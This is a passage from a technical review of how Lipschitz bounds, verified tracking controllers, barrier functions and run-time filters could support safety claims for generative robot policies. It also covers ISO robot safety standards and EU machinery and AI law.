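| 20 | 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm |

Longer chunks give a smaller worst-case bound because the policy has fewer chances to respond to its own deviations. This is an advantage only if its responses might increase those deviations. A stabilising policy has fewer chances to correct them, and on a robot with $A = 1.1$ an uncorrected deviation grows 117-fold over 50 steps.

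Chunks can also destabilise a policy that is stable when queried at every step. If the policy $a = -5(y - g)$ repeats its first command five times, the gripper overshoots $g$ and ends 1.5 times as far from it as it started. A policy trained on chunks would normally avoid this by outputting a correction that tapers off. Many systems also execute only the first part of each chunk. A policy can also output feedback controllers instead of raw commands, as those of Block and colleagues do, so that corrections continue between queries.

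### Verifying the controller instead of the generator

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) does not bound the generative model. The model produces a complete reference path before the robot moves, and a small neural network, the tracking controller, steers the robot along it. The controller's inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path. Once the path is fixed, it is a list of constants, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network that generated it.

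The verifier treats 100 control steps of the robot and its controller as a single computation. From a box of possible starting states and a box of possible disturbances, it computes a box for each step that contains every state the robot could be in at that step. It computes these boxes using upper and lower bounds that are linear in the inputs. The path is safe for all those starting states and disturbances if none of the computed boxes overlaps an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal.

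This works because the controllers are tiny. Most have two hidden layers of eight neurons each. When Nath and colleagues tried to verify a neural planner with three layers of 256 neurons directly, the boxes grew without limit even though the actual trajectories stayed bounded.

They build a library by sampling paths from the generative model and keeping only those that pass. Before the robot moves, the model generates a new path, and the robot follows the library path closest to it. A shifted camera could change which path the robot follows, but every path in the library is safe from anywhere in the same starting box. The hybrid policies that first choose a side rely on the same principle.

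With a diffusion planner for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 sampled paths were safe when executed directly, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller but no verification. For a flow-matching planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5% of 108 paths. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, drew the paths for a wheeled robot, the tracking controller alone kept only 16% of 50 trials safe. In each case, 100% of the paths the library certifies are safe, but it achieves this by discarding every path that fails verification. The result therefore doesn't show that the planners improved, and the robot has no path to follow if every sampled path fails.

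Verification can also find problems that random testing almost always misses. In one million simulated flights along one path, the drone hit the obstacle only seven times, but the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle immediately. Overlap doesn't prove that a collision is possible, since the boxes are larger than the set of states the drone can reach, but the seven simulated collisions confirm that it is.

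Nath and colleagues do the calculation before deployment. It took about two minutes for five seconds of planar flight and 36 minutes for five seconds with a full 12-state drone model. They also prove that the library matches the generative model more closely as it grows. If each newly generated path has a 10% chance of being close enough to the one the robot needs, 30 samples contain such a path with 95% probability. For long paths with many distinct alternatives, the chance per sample could be much lower than 10%.

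The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, a known limit on disturbances, known obstacle positions and an exact measurement of the robot's state. It therefore still holds when a camera is shifted only if that camera is used by the planner alone. If the same camera also locates the robot or the obstacles, the boxes have to be enlarged to cover its error, which the published tests don't do. In both demonstrations on a physical wheeled robot, the measured motion stayed within the computed boxes.

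Other planners correct the generated path at run time. For example, *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2026) combines a flow-matching planner with control barrier functions.

### A diffusion model inside the proof

*Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does include the generative model in its analysis. A simulated drone must fly through a series of gates. Given the track's identity and the gate size, a diffusion network generates a path of 32 points with speeds, which a standard flight controller follows. The network learns one correction for the track and another for the gate size and adds them, so that it can handle combinations absent from its training data. On such combinations, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates, compared with all 30 when it used a network trained on them.

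The proof starts from an error of at most $\varepsilon_s$ in the network's output. This error comes from adding the corrections separately, from imperfect training and from the difference between the new task and a training task. Sampling turns it into an error of at most $C\varepsilon_s$ in the path. The proof then assumes that the drone and its flight controller contract by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, with gain $B$ from the path to the drone's state and a disturbance of at most $w$. If the drone starts in the right place, it stays within

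$$R = \frac{B\,C\,\varepsilon_s + w}{1 - \lambda}$$

of the nominal trajectory. If that trajectory passes through the centre of every gate and $R$ is smaller than the gates' half-width, the drone passes them all.

Almost all the difficulty is in estimating $C$. For one track, Grönwall's inequality gives about 840,000, while the measured value was about 0.3. Multiplying the network's Jacobians along one sampling run, instead of their norms, gives 4.0 because it accounts for the directions in which errors grow and shrink.

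Even with the smaller $C$, the radius ranges from 25.9 to 207 m over the 20 feasible tasks. It falls to between 2.46 and 17 m when calculated from the largest output error found along each sampling run instead of a worst case over all inputs. The gates have half-widths of 0.3 to 1 m, so the certificate still fails for every task. Mitra and colleagues therefore describe the certificate as a diagnostic of robustness and not a guarantee of success.

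These radii aren't certified bounds for this drone either. $B$, $\lambda$ and $w$ are default values (0.05, 0.9 and 0.01), not measurements. The product of Jacobians is a linear approximation with no proven bound on its error, and it applies to only one noise vector. For some combinations outside the training data, other noise vectors raised $C$ into the hundreds. Using the measured amplification instead gives a radius of 0.59 m, which is small enough for the two wider gate sizes. But in simulation, two trajectories that this radius should cover were up to 2.37 m apart, so at least one of the constants must be too small.

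The formula also has no term for feedback through the policy, which is correct for a path generated once per race. If the policy took new observations during the flight, the feedback would add $B L_o$ to $\lambda$, and with the default values, contraction could be proved only if $L_o$ were below 2. Mitra and colleagues also tried the calculation on a policy that flies through a single gate using camera images, and got a radius of about 2,000 m.

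The generative model determines the size of the bound, and the flight controller's assumed contraction keeps the bound from growing during the flight. A camera shift could enter the same formula as an output error of $\ell_o\delta$, but the published certificate covers changes of task, not camera shifts.

### Certificates that don't compare two runs

A contraction proof requires different runs to converge, which is more than safety needs. Two robots that pass a post on opposite sides move apart, but both may reach the goal. A Lyapunov-barrier certificate allows this. It is a function $V$ of the state that is at most $\beta$ at starting states, is above $\beta$ at unsafe states, and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step until the robot reaches the goal. The robot can't enter an unsafe state, because $V$ would have to rise. It must eventually reach the goal, because $V$ is bounded below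 and can't fall by $\varepsilon$ forever.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train $V$ as a neural network and extend the guarantee to errors in the robot's next state. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, an error of size $\rho$ raises it by at most $L_V\rho$. The value therefore still falls at every step if

$$\rho \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{L_V}.$$

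$L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the certificate $V$. The policy's own constant, $L_o$, matters if the error comes from a sensor. A camera shift of $\delta$ moves the next state by at most $B L_o \delta$, so any shift below $\varepsilon/(L_V B L_o)$ is safe. These errors don't accumulate over the task, because $V$ has to decrease from every relevant state, including those that earlier errors led to. Wang and colleagues don't derive this bound and leave observation errors to future work.

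The experiments compared four ways of training $V$ on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and docking a vehicle in two dimensions. The attacks in the table push the next state in the direction that raises $V$ the most, and all sizes are measured by the largest change in any entry of the state.

| Training of $V$ | Certified error, pendulum | Success under attacks of 0.01, pendulum | Certified error, docking | Success under attacks of 0.05, docking |
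|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 34% |
| Limit on $L_V$ | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 83% |
| Larger required fall in $V$ | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 86% |
| Attacks during training | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 17% |

Limiting $L_V$ gave the largest certified error on both tasks, but the certificates came from a verifier that analysed the network directly, not from the Lipschitz formula. For docking, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $L_V$ is limited to 1 in Euclidean distance. Because the state has four entries, that limit becomes 2 when distance is measured by the largest entry. The formula therefore covers errors only up to 0.005, while the verifier certified 0.0172. On the pendulum, the formula gives about 0.0012, which is less than the verifier certified for ordinary training. The Lipschitz limit was useful mainly because it made the trained network easier to certify.

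Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any of the four methods on either task. As with the drone, random testing alone would have made the least robust version look safe.

These policies have two hidden layers of 20 or 128 neurons and choose one action per state. For a generative policy, $V$ would have to decrease for every noise vector. It could in principle do so even if some vectors send the robot left and others right, but the verifier would have to analyse the sampler together with the robot's dynamics.

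### When the robot touches something

None of these works tests a robot that has to grip, push or insert anything. In such tasks, $A$ and $B$ may not exist. Suppose the gripper moves down 10 mm per step near the edge of the drawer. It keeps going if it starts 0.1 mm to one side of the edge, but stops if it starts 0.1 mm to the other. Two positions that were 0.2 mm apart can be up to 10 mm apart one step later, a ratio of 50. The ratio grows without limit as the starting positions get closer together. The same problem arises with actions, because a slightly weaker grip can make the robot drop the bowl instead of lifting it.

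Real surfaces compress a little, which makes the dynamics continuous but very steep. With a contact stiffness of 100,000 N/m, pressing 0.1 mm further adds 10 N of force.

A small difference in position can also cause a large difference in velocity when contact happens at different times. If two grippers descend at 100 mm/s and one is 1 mm ahead, it touches the table 10 milliseconds earlier. During those 10 milliseconds, one gripper is still and the other is moving, so their velocities differ by 100 mm/s. Halving the gap halves the time but doesn't change the difference in velocity. A bound that includes velocity therefore can't be small throughout the motion, even if both grippers end up in the same place.

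The recursion remains useful for avoiding contact. If the deviation is at most 2.5 mm and the nominal path clears the drawer by 5 mm, neither run touches it, so constants that hold in free space are enough. For deliberate contact, an engineer would have to divide the task into phases and prove that every shifted run makes the same contacts in the same order. Contact can also reduce the deviation, since a drawer pushed against its stop ends up in the same position despite small earlier errors.

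Limiting a robot's position does not by itself limit the force it exerts. A stiffer low-level controller contracts faster and follows the commanded path more closely, but it also pushes harder against an obstacle. If an obstacle holds the hand 2.5 mm from its commanded position, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces 2.5 N of force, and 10,000 N/m produces 25 N.

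## What a safety claim needs beyond the bound

To conclude from a Lipschitz bound that a robot won't hit anything, a manufacturer needs five premises:

1. Every input change that occurs in use lies in the perturbation set.
2. The proof of the constant covers the software that the robot actually runs.
3. Without those input changes the robot is safe, and it stays at least a known margin away from anything unsafe.
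4. Deviations from that safe motion stay bounded while the robot reacts to its own deviations.
5. The largest possible deviation is smaller than the margin.

If all five are true, the robot's motion never changes enough to become unsafe. If any one is false, the robot may still be safe, but the argument no longer proves it.

Control engineers already rely on the last three premises in tube-based model predictive control, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes. One controller plans a path that keeps a margin from every constraint, and another holds the robot inside a tube around that path. The planner sets the margin to match the width of the tube, so the robot's deviation from the path stays within the margin. A generative policy has no such planner, and its margin is whatever it learned from the demonstrations.

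Brunke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of method: those that encourage a robot to respect a constraint, those that guarantee it with a stated probability, and those that guarantee it always. A gradient penalty is of the first kind and a conformal radius is of the second. A certified $L_o$ always holds, but a safety claim based on it is only as strong as its weakest premise. If the evidence that the robot behaves safely with the camera in place comes from trials, the safety claim also holds only with some probability.

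### Which changes the perturbation set has to cover

Most changes in a workplace are large when measured in pixels. In an 84 by 84 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, a lamp that brightens every value by 0.1 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 14.5. A hand that covers a tenth of the image and alters those values by 0.5 changes it by 23. If the command may move by at most 20 mm in response to the hand, $L_o$ must be below 0.9 mm per unit. A policy that reacts so weakly to every image within that distance hardly uses its camera.

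A small response is also the wrong goal when somebody reaches into the robot's path. The robot should then change its motion a lot, so a certificate that its motion would change only slightly would guarantee dangerous behaviour.

Engineers can avoid the pixel problem by describing the set in terms of physical causes. Six numbers give the camera's position and orientation, and a few more give the brightness and colour of the light. Coverage is then a claim about the mount and the lamps, which an engineer can check. For example, the camera could photograph a fixed marker before each task. If its position can be measured from the photograph to within 0.2 mm, the robot can stop whenever the measured shift exceeds 0.8 mm. If the robot continues, the true shift at the time of the check was at most 1 mm.

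This works only for causes that somebody has listed and can model. Dirt on the lens, reflections and unfamiliar objects have no such short description. A second network could flag unusual images, but it would miss some, and those misses would weaken the safety claim.

Separate guarantees for separate causes don't automatically combine. If one enclosure covers camera shifts and another covers brightness changes, both computed around the same original image, neither covers a shifted camera in a brighter room. The two limits can be added only if the brightness guarantee also holds around every shifted image. A global Lipschitz constant ensures this, but a local bound has to cover the combined set of shifts and brightness changes.

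### The software that the robot runs

A proof usually treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds at every operation. If the software rounds a command between −1 and 1 to one of 256 levels, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and an arbitrarily small input change can move the command by a whole level. Strictly, the rounded policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. If rounding moves the final action by at most $e$, the bound for the deployed policy $\hat\pi$ becomes

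$$\|\hat\pi(z,o) - \hat\pi(z,o')\| \;\le\; L_o\,\delta + 2e.$$

The sampler can amplify rounding errors just as it amplifies a camera shift. With ten steps and $\ell_x = 5$, an error of 0.004 in the velocity at every step can shift the action by as much as 0.045, so the extra term $2e$ is 0.09. At 50 mm per unit of command, that is 4.5 mm, which fits within a 20 mm clearance but not within a peg's 0.1 mm clearance.

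The proof also has to cover everything between the camera and the network, such as image compression and resizing. A new camera driver can change the overall function even when the network's weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it invalidates the certificate. Recomputing a product of layer norms takes little time, but the manufacturer also has to repeat the tests of the robot's ordinary behaviour. The new EU machinery rules require manufacturers to provide security updates throughout a machine's expected lifetime, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG. Such an update may leave the network unchanged but replace the library that does its arithmetic, which changes $e$.

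### Safe behaviour before the shift

Evidence that the robot is safe before the camera shifts usually comes from trials. After 300 trials without a collision, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of tasks result in a collision. Each trial also has to record how close the robot came to anything unsafe, because the argument depends on that margin. If the bound allows a deviation of 10 mm and the robot never came within 10 mm of an obstacle in the 300 trials, the 1% limit also applies with the camera shifted, without any new trials.

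The margin has to be determined before deployment, because a robot with a shifted camera doesn't have the image the unshifted camera would have taken. If a customer later puts a bin beside the drawer, the recorded margin no longer applies. A separate sensor could measure the clearance during use. Alternatively, the robot could follow only paths verified in advance, as in the library of Nath and colleagues, provided the verifier is given the bin's position.

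The premise about closed-loop motion can easily fail, since the same $L_o$ allowed a deviation of 1 mm under one policy and metres under another. An engineer can support the premise with a proof of contraction or a verified tracking controller, but neither covers what happens when the gripper touches something.

Comparing the largest deviation with the smallest margin can also be needlessly strict. An arm might have 20 mm of clearance for half a second at the edge of the drawer and 300 mm for the rest of the task. Checking the deviation against the margin at each control step avoids rejecting a policy for a large deviation in open space.

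When the premises hold only with some probability, their failure rates add up. If each of the five premises fails in at most 1% of tasks, the argument can fail in up to 5% of tasks.

### A 20 mm clearance

Suppose a gripper has to pass a post with 20 mm to spare. The policy outputs the gripper's next position using a position reading that can be wrong by 1 mm. For a single action, $L_o$ can then be at most 20 mm per mm. The table adds further sources of error one at a time.

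| What the budget includes | Clearance left | Largest $L_o$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1 mm reading error, for one action | 20 mm | 20 |
| The arm also misses its commanded position by up to 2 mm | 18 mm | 18 |
| The post may also be up to 5 mm from where the plan places it | 13 mm | 13 |
| Deviations in the commands also build up, with 80% of each carrying over to the next step | 13 mm | 2.6 |

The last row divides by five because $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. The requirement is not extreme, because a policy that positions the gripper relative to an object has to move its final position by 1 mm for every millimetre the object moves, and this budget allows a total of 13.

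For camera images, no certified bound reported for a trained generative policy is close to tight enough to support a safety claim. In the camera study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, even the tighter of the two computed bounds allows a single command to change by 95 mm, if one unit of command is 50 mm as in the robosuite example.

Their calibrated radius of 5.6 mm does fit within the clearance for one control step. But it isn't a certified bound, and a chunk contains ten steps. If all ten were wrong by 5.6 mm in the same direction, and each command adds to the previous position, the gripper would end up 56 mm off. (Their shifts also include rotations of up to 1°, so their problem is harder than a 1 mm error in position.)

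The drone certificate of Mitra and colleagues failed for every task. The verified paths of Nath and colleagues could meet a requirement like this one, but their proof does not cover the generative model.

### Failure rates in robot safety standards

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and the complete installation in another. The 2025 edition added the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO had previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. The standard concentrates on safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate or limiting its speed when someone comes near.

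ISO 13849 grades the control systems that carry out these functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level covers a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default, and the 2025 edition gives more explicit requirements for individual functions. The last column below, which is calculated and not part of the standard, gives the failure-free running time needed to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system's dangerous failure rate is below the level's upper limit.

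| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 3.4 years |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 114 years |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |

Manufacturers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the components, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system itself detects, rather than testing for 340 years. That works for relays and sensors, but a network can output a bad command while every component works correctly, and the calculation has no failure rate for that. ISO 13849 treats software errors as systematic faults and requires manufacturers to control them through specifications, reviews and tests during development.

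The rates still give a sense of scale. If a policy exceeds its calibrated radius in 1% of one-minute tasks, it does so 0.6 times an hour. Most of these cases would harm nobody, but to reach level d this way, fewer than one in 600,000 could be dangerous. Similarly, if a camera mount slips out of the certified range undetected once in 10,000 hours, the certificate lapses at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, a hundred times the upper limit of level d.

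ISO has also published guidance on AI with IEC, the international electrical standards body. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions, including designs in which a conventional system supervises the learned one. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more relevant to Lipschitz bounds. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and such an assessment could produce a certified bound. But the standard doesn't specify how small the bound must be for a robot, or how to convert it into a performance level.

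### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG. Machines with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning must stay within defined limits however that behaviour develops. If such a system performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. Gowling WLG takes this requirement to cover any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions, but a policy whose weights stay fixed after training may not count as "self-evolving".

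The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has separate rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how those rules apply to machinery. Since 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's provisions have applied directly to machinery. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own high-risk rules start on the same day for AI in other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately.

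Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific obligations until the Commission acts. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record that would explain why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply in full. Both are right, and the size of the gap depends on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act, but EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that standards addressing AI under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available.

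It is unclear whether a generative policy counts as a safety component. The European Union's new definition excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation and includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings a heavy arm near people seems to qualify, but a manufacturer could argue that a separate, safety-rated stop makes the policy's failures harmless, and the definition leaves room for dispute about that.

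Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't specify a measure or a number. It is one of the requirements that the Commission has to carry over to machinery. A manufacturer could therefore include a Lipschitz bound in the technical documentation, together with evidence for the other premises. Neither the ISO standards nor the EU laws treat such a bound as sufficient proof of safety.

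The list of requirements to carry over for machinery omits Article 25 of the AI Act. Under that article, which the Omnibus strengthened, the original provider of an AI system must give information and technical access to a company that turns it into a high-risk system. The omission matters for bounds because a robot maker that fine-tunes another company's policy through a remote service may never see the weights, and it can't compute a bound without them.

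### Constraining the generated path

Another approach leaves the policy's sensitivity unlimited and restricts what the robot executes. Many of these methods use a barrier function $b$, which is positive at safe positions and negative at unsafe ones. For a post, $b$ could be the signed distance from the post's surface.

SafeFlowMatcher, the planner of Yang and colleagues, first generates a complete path without any safety check, usually in a single sampling step. It then refines the path over further steps. At each one, it makes the smallest change to the velocity $u$ of every waypoint $x$ that satisfies

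$$\nabla b(x) \cdot u + k\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(b(x) - m\big)\,\big|b(x) - m\big|^{\rho} \;\ge\; 0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $m$ is a small safety margin and $k$ sets how quickly unsafe waypoints have to move. (An extra term can relax the condition early in the refinement.) If a waypoint falls short of the margin by $g$, the shortfall has to shrink at a rate of at least $k g^{\rho}$. It therefore reaches zero within a time of $g^{1-\rho}/\big(k(1-\rho)\big)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, $k = 2$ and a shortfall of 0.81, this takes at most 0.9, just before the refinement ends at 1. With $\rho = 1$, the shortfall might only decay exponentially and never quite disappear.

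Yang and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated maze with two forbidden regions, using 100 trials per method. Without the barrier, paths from the same model entered both regions. With the barrier, every path stayed outside them, and the average score was still 1.632. Applying barrier conditions throughout sampling, starting from pure noise, worked less well. In three flow-matching versions of that approach, between 12% and 100% of the paths had gaps because some waypoints got stuck near a forbidden region.

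On a block-stacking task, the planner scored 0.76 and two other constrained planners scored 0.72 and 0.73, a small difference given standard deviations of about 0.05. With only four refinement steps, the planner generated a maze path in 0.023 seconds, so it can be fast enough for repeated planning.

The guarantee covers the waypoints, not the motion between them. If two waypoints 20 mm apart both touch the edge of a round post with a radius of 50 mm, the straight line between them cuts 1 mm into the post. A margin can allow for that. The proof also treats the refinement as continuous, while the program takes finite steps, so the finished path is worth checking. Because the method uses no model of the robot's dynamics, the robot may be unable to follow a path that the planner certifies.

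Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *UniConFlow*, include the dynamics. Their method steers the sampler so that each state in the finished path follows from the previous state and action, every state is safe, and every action is within the robot's limits. These conditions may be violated early in sampling, but the violation has to stay below a reference value that reaches zero at the end. One suitable reference is

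$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{-t/(1-t)},$$

which falls to 37% of its initial value halfway through and to about 0.01% at $t = 0.9$. At each moment, an optimisation chooses the steering input that enforces these limits. The guarantee requires known, differentiable formulas for the dynamics and every constraint, which are hard to provide for a gripper pushing a drawer.

Ding, Duan and colleagues (2025) need no such formulas in *Towards Safe Imitation Learning via Potential Field-Guided Flow Matching*. They estimate where the demonstrations are dense and add a field that pushes the generated actions towards those regions. They report significantly fewer collisions than policies without the field. The method encourages safety but does not guarantee it. The field depends on the action, not the observation, so if someone moves an obstacle into a previously free region, the field keeps steering the robot there.

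### Run-time filters

A run-time filter checks each command just before the robot executes it. If the command would violate a barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it. Unlike constrained generation, the filter can react to the robot's current state at every control step.

For the post with 20 mm of clearance, if a filter measures the gripper's position relative to the post to within 1 mm, an extra 1 mm of clearance covers that error, whatever the policy's $L_o$. Even if a shifted camera led the policy to issue a wildly wrong command, the filter would still stop the gripper short of the post. But if the filter locates the post with the same shifted camera, it also needs a bound on the position error caused by the shift.

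Filters also depend on a model of the robot. A common fix for an imperfect model is to add a safety margin that covers its error, and to set the margin by conformal calibration on recorded runs. But Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that the filter then changes the robot's motion, so the runs used for calibration no longer represent how the robot moves.

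In their counterexample, the model predicts that the command $u$ moves the system at velocity $u$, but the true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, where $x$ is the position. Positions of zero or more are safe. During calibration, a constant command of −1 always moves the system right, away from danger. Over one unit of time, the 90th percentile of the model's error is about 6.2, which the filter uses as its margin. Near $x = 0$, the filter then commands at least 6.2. The model predicts that this will move the system right, but it moves the system left, out of the safe set. The model's error at that command is at least 12.3, twice the margin.

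Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by updating the filter in small steps. They collect new runs after each update and limit how much the model's error can grow from one version to the next.

### Limits on speed and force

The protections that standards recognise don't involve the policy. With speed and separation monitoring, a safety-rated sensor stops the robot before a person can reach it. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, and the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake. In those 0.3 seconds the person covers 480 mm and the arm about 100 mm, so the sensor has to trigger the stop when they are about 580 mm apart, plus an allowance for sensor error.

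Where contact is allowed, a limit on speed can keep its force acceptable. In a simple collision model, all the energy of the impact goes into compressing a spring of stiffness $k_c$, so an effective moving mass $M$ may travel at up to

$$v = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{M k_c}}.$$

With a force limit of 140 N, a mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the maximum speed is 0.36 m/s for every policy, sampler and camera position.

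These limits make the robot slower, and they cover only the hazards they were designed for. An arm that moves at 0.36 m/s can still pour hot soup over someone or press a blade against a hand.

### What a Lipschitz bound could add

A filter can keep the robot safe while making it useless, for example by stopping it at every step. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the filter has to change a command. If the original command $a$ passes the filter and a camera shift changes it by at most $L_o\delta$, then $a$ is a permitted command within $L_o\delta$ of the new one. The filter picks the nearest permitted command, so its correction is never larger than that. With $L_o = 2$ and a 1 mm shift, the correction is at most 2 mm, which probably won't make the task fail.

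The filtered policy keeps the bound $L_o$ if the permitted commands form a fixed convex set, because moving two points to their nearest points in such a set never increases the distance between them. The permitted commands around a post don't form a convex set. Two commands 0.1 mm apart, one on each side of the centre line, can end up 100 mm apart after the filter sends them to opposite sides of the post. The robot stays safe, but the filtered policy no longer has a useful Lipschitz constant.

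A bound could also help calibrate a filter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive their limit on the growth in model error from the sensitivity of the robot's trajectory to changes in the filter. When the filter corrects a generative policy, that sensitivity depends partly on how strongly the policy reacts to a different state. A proven $L_o$ could bound that reaction, although their work doesn't cover generative policies.

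A Lipschitz bound may be most useful for hazards that are hard to write as constraints. Nobody has a simple barrier function for carrying a full bowl of soup without spilling it or picking up a ripe tomato without crushing it. But an engineer can add errors of up to 2 mm to the robot's commands during testing and count the spills. If a camera shift provably changes the commands by no more than 2 mm, those tests are also evidence about shifted cameras. Random errors may miss the worst combination, though, and in closed loop the 2 mm has to include how the policy reacts to its own deviations.
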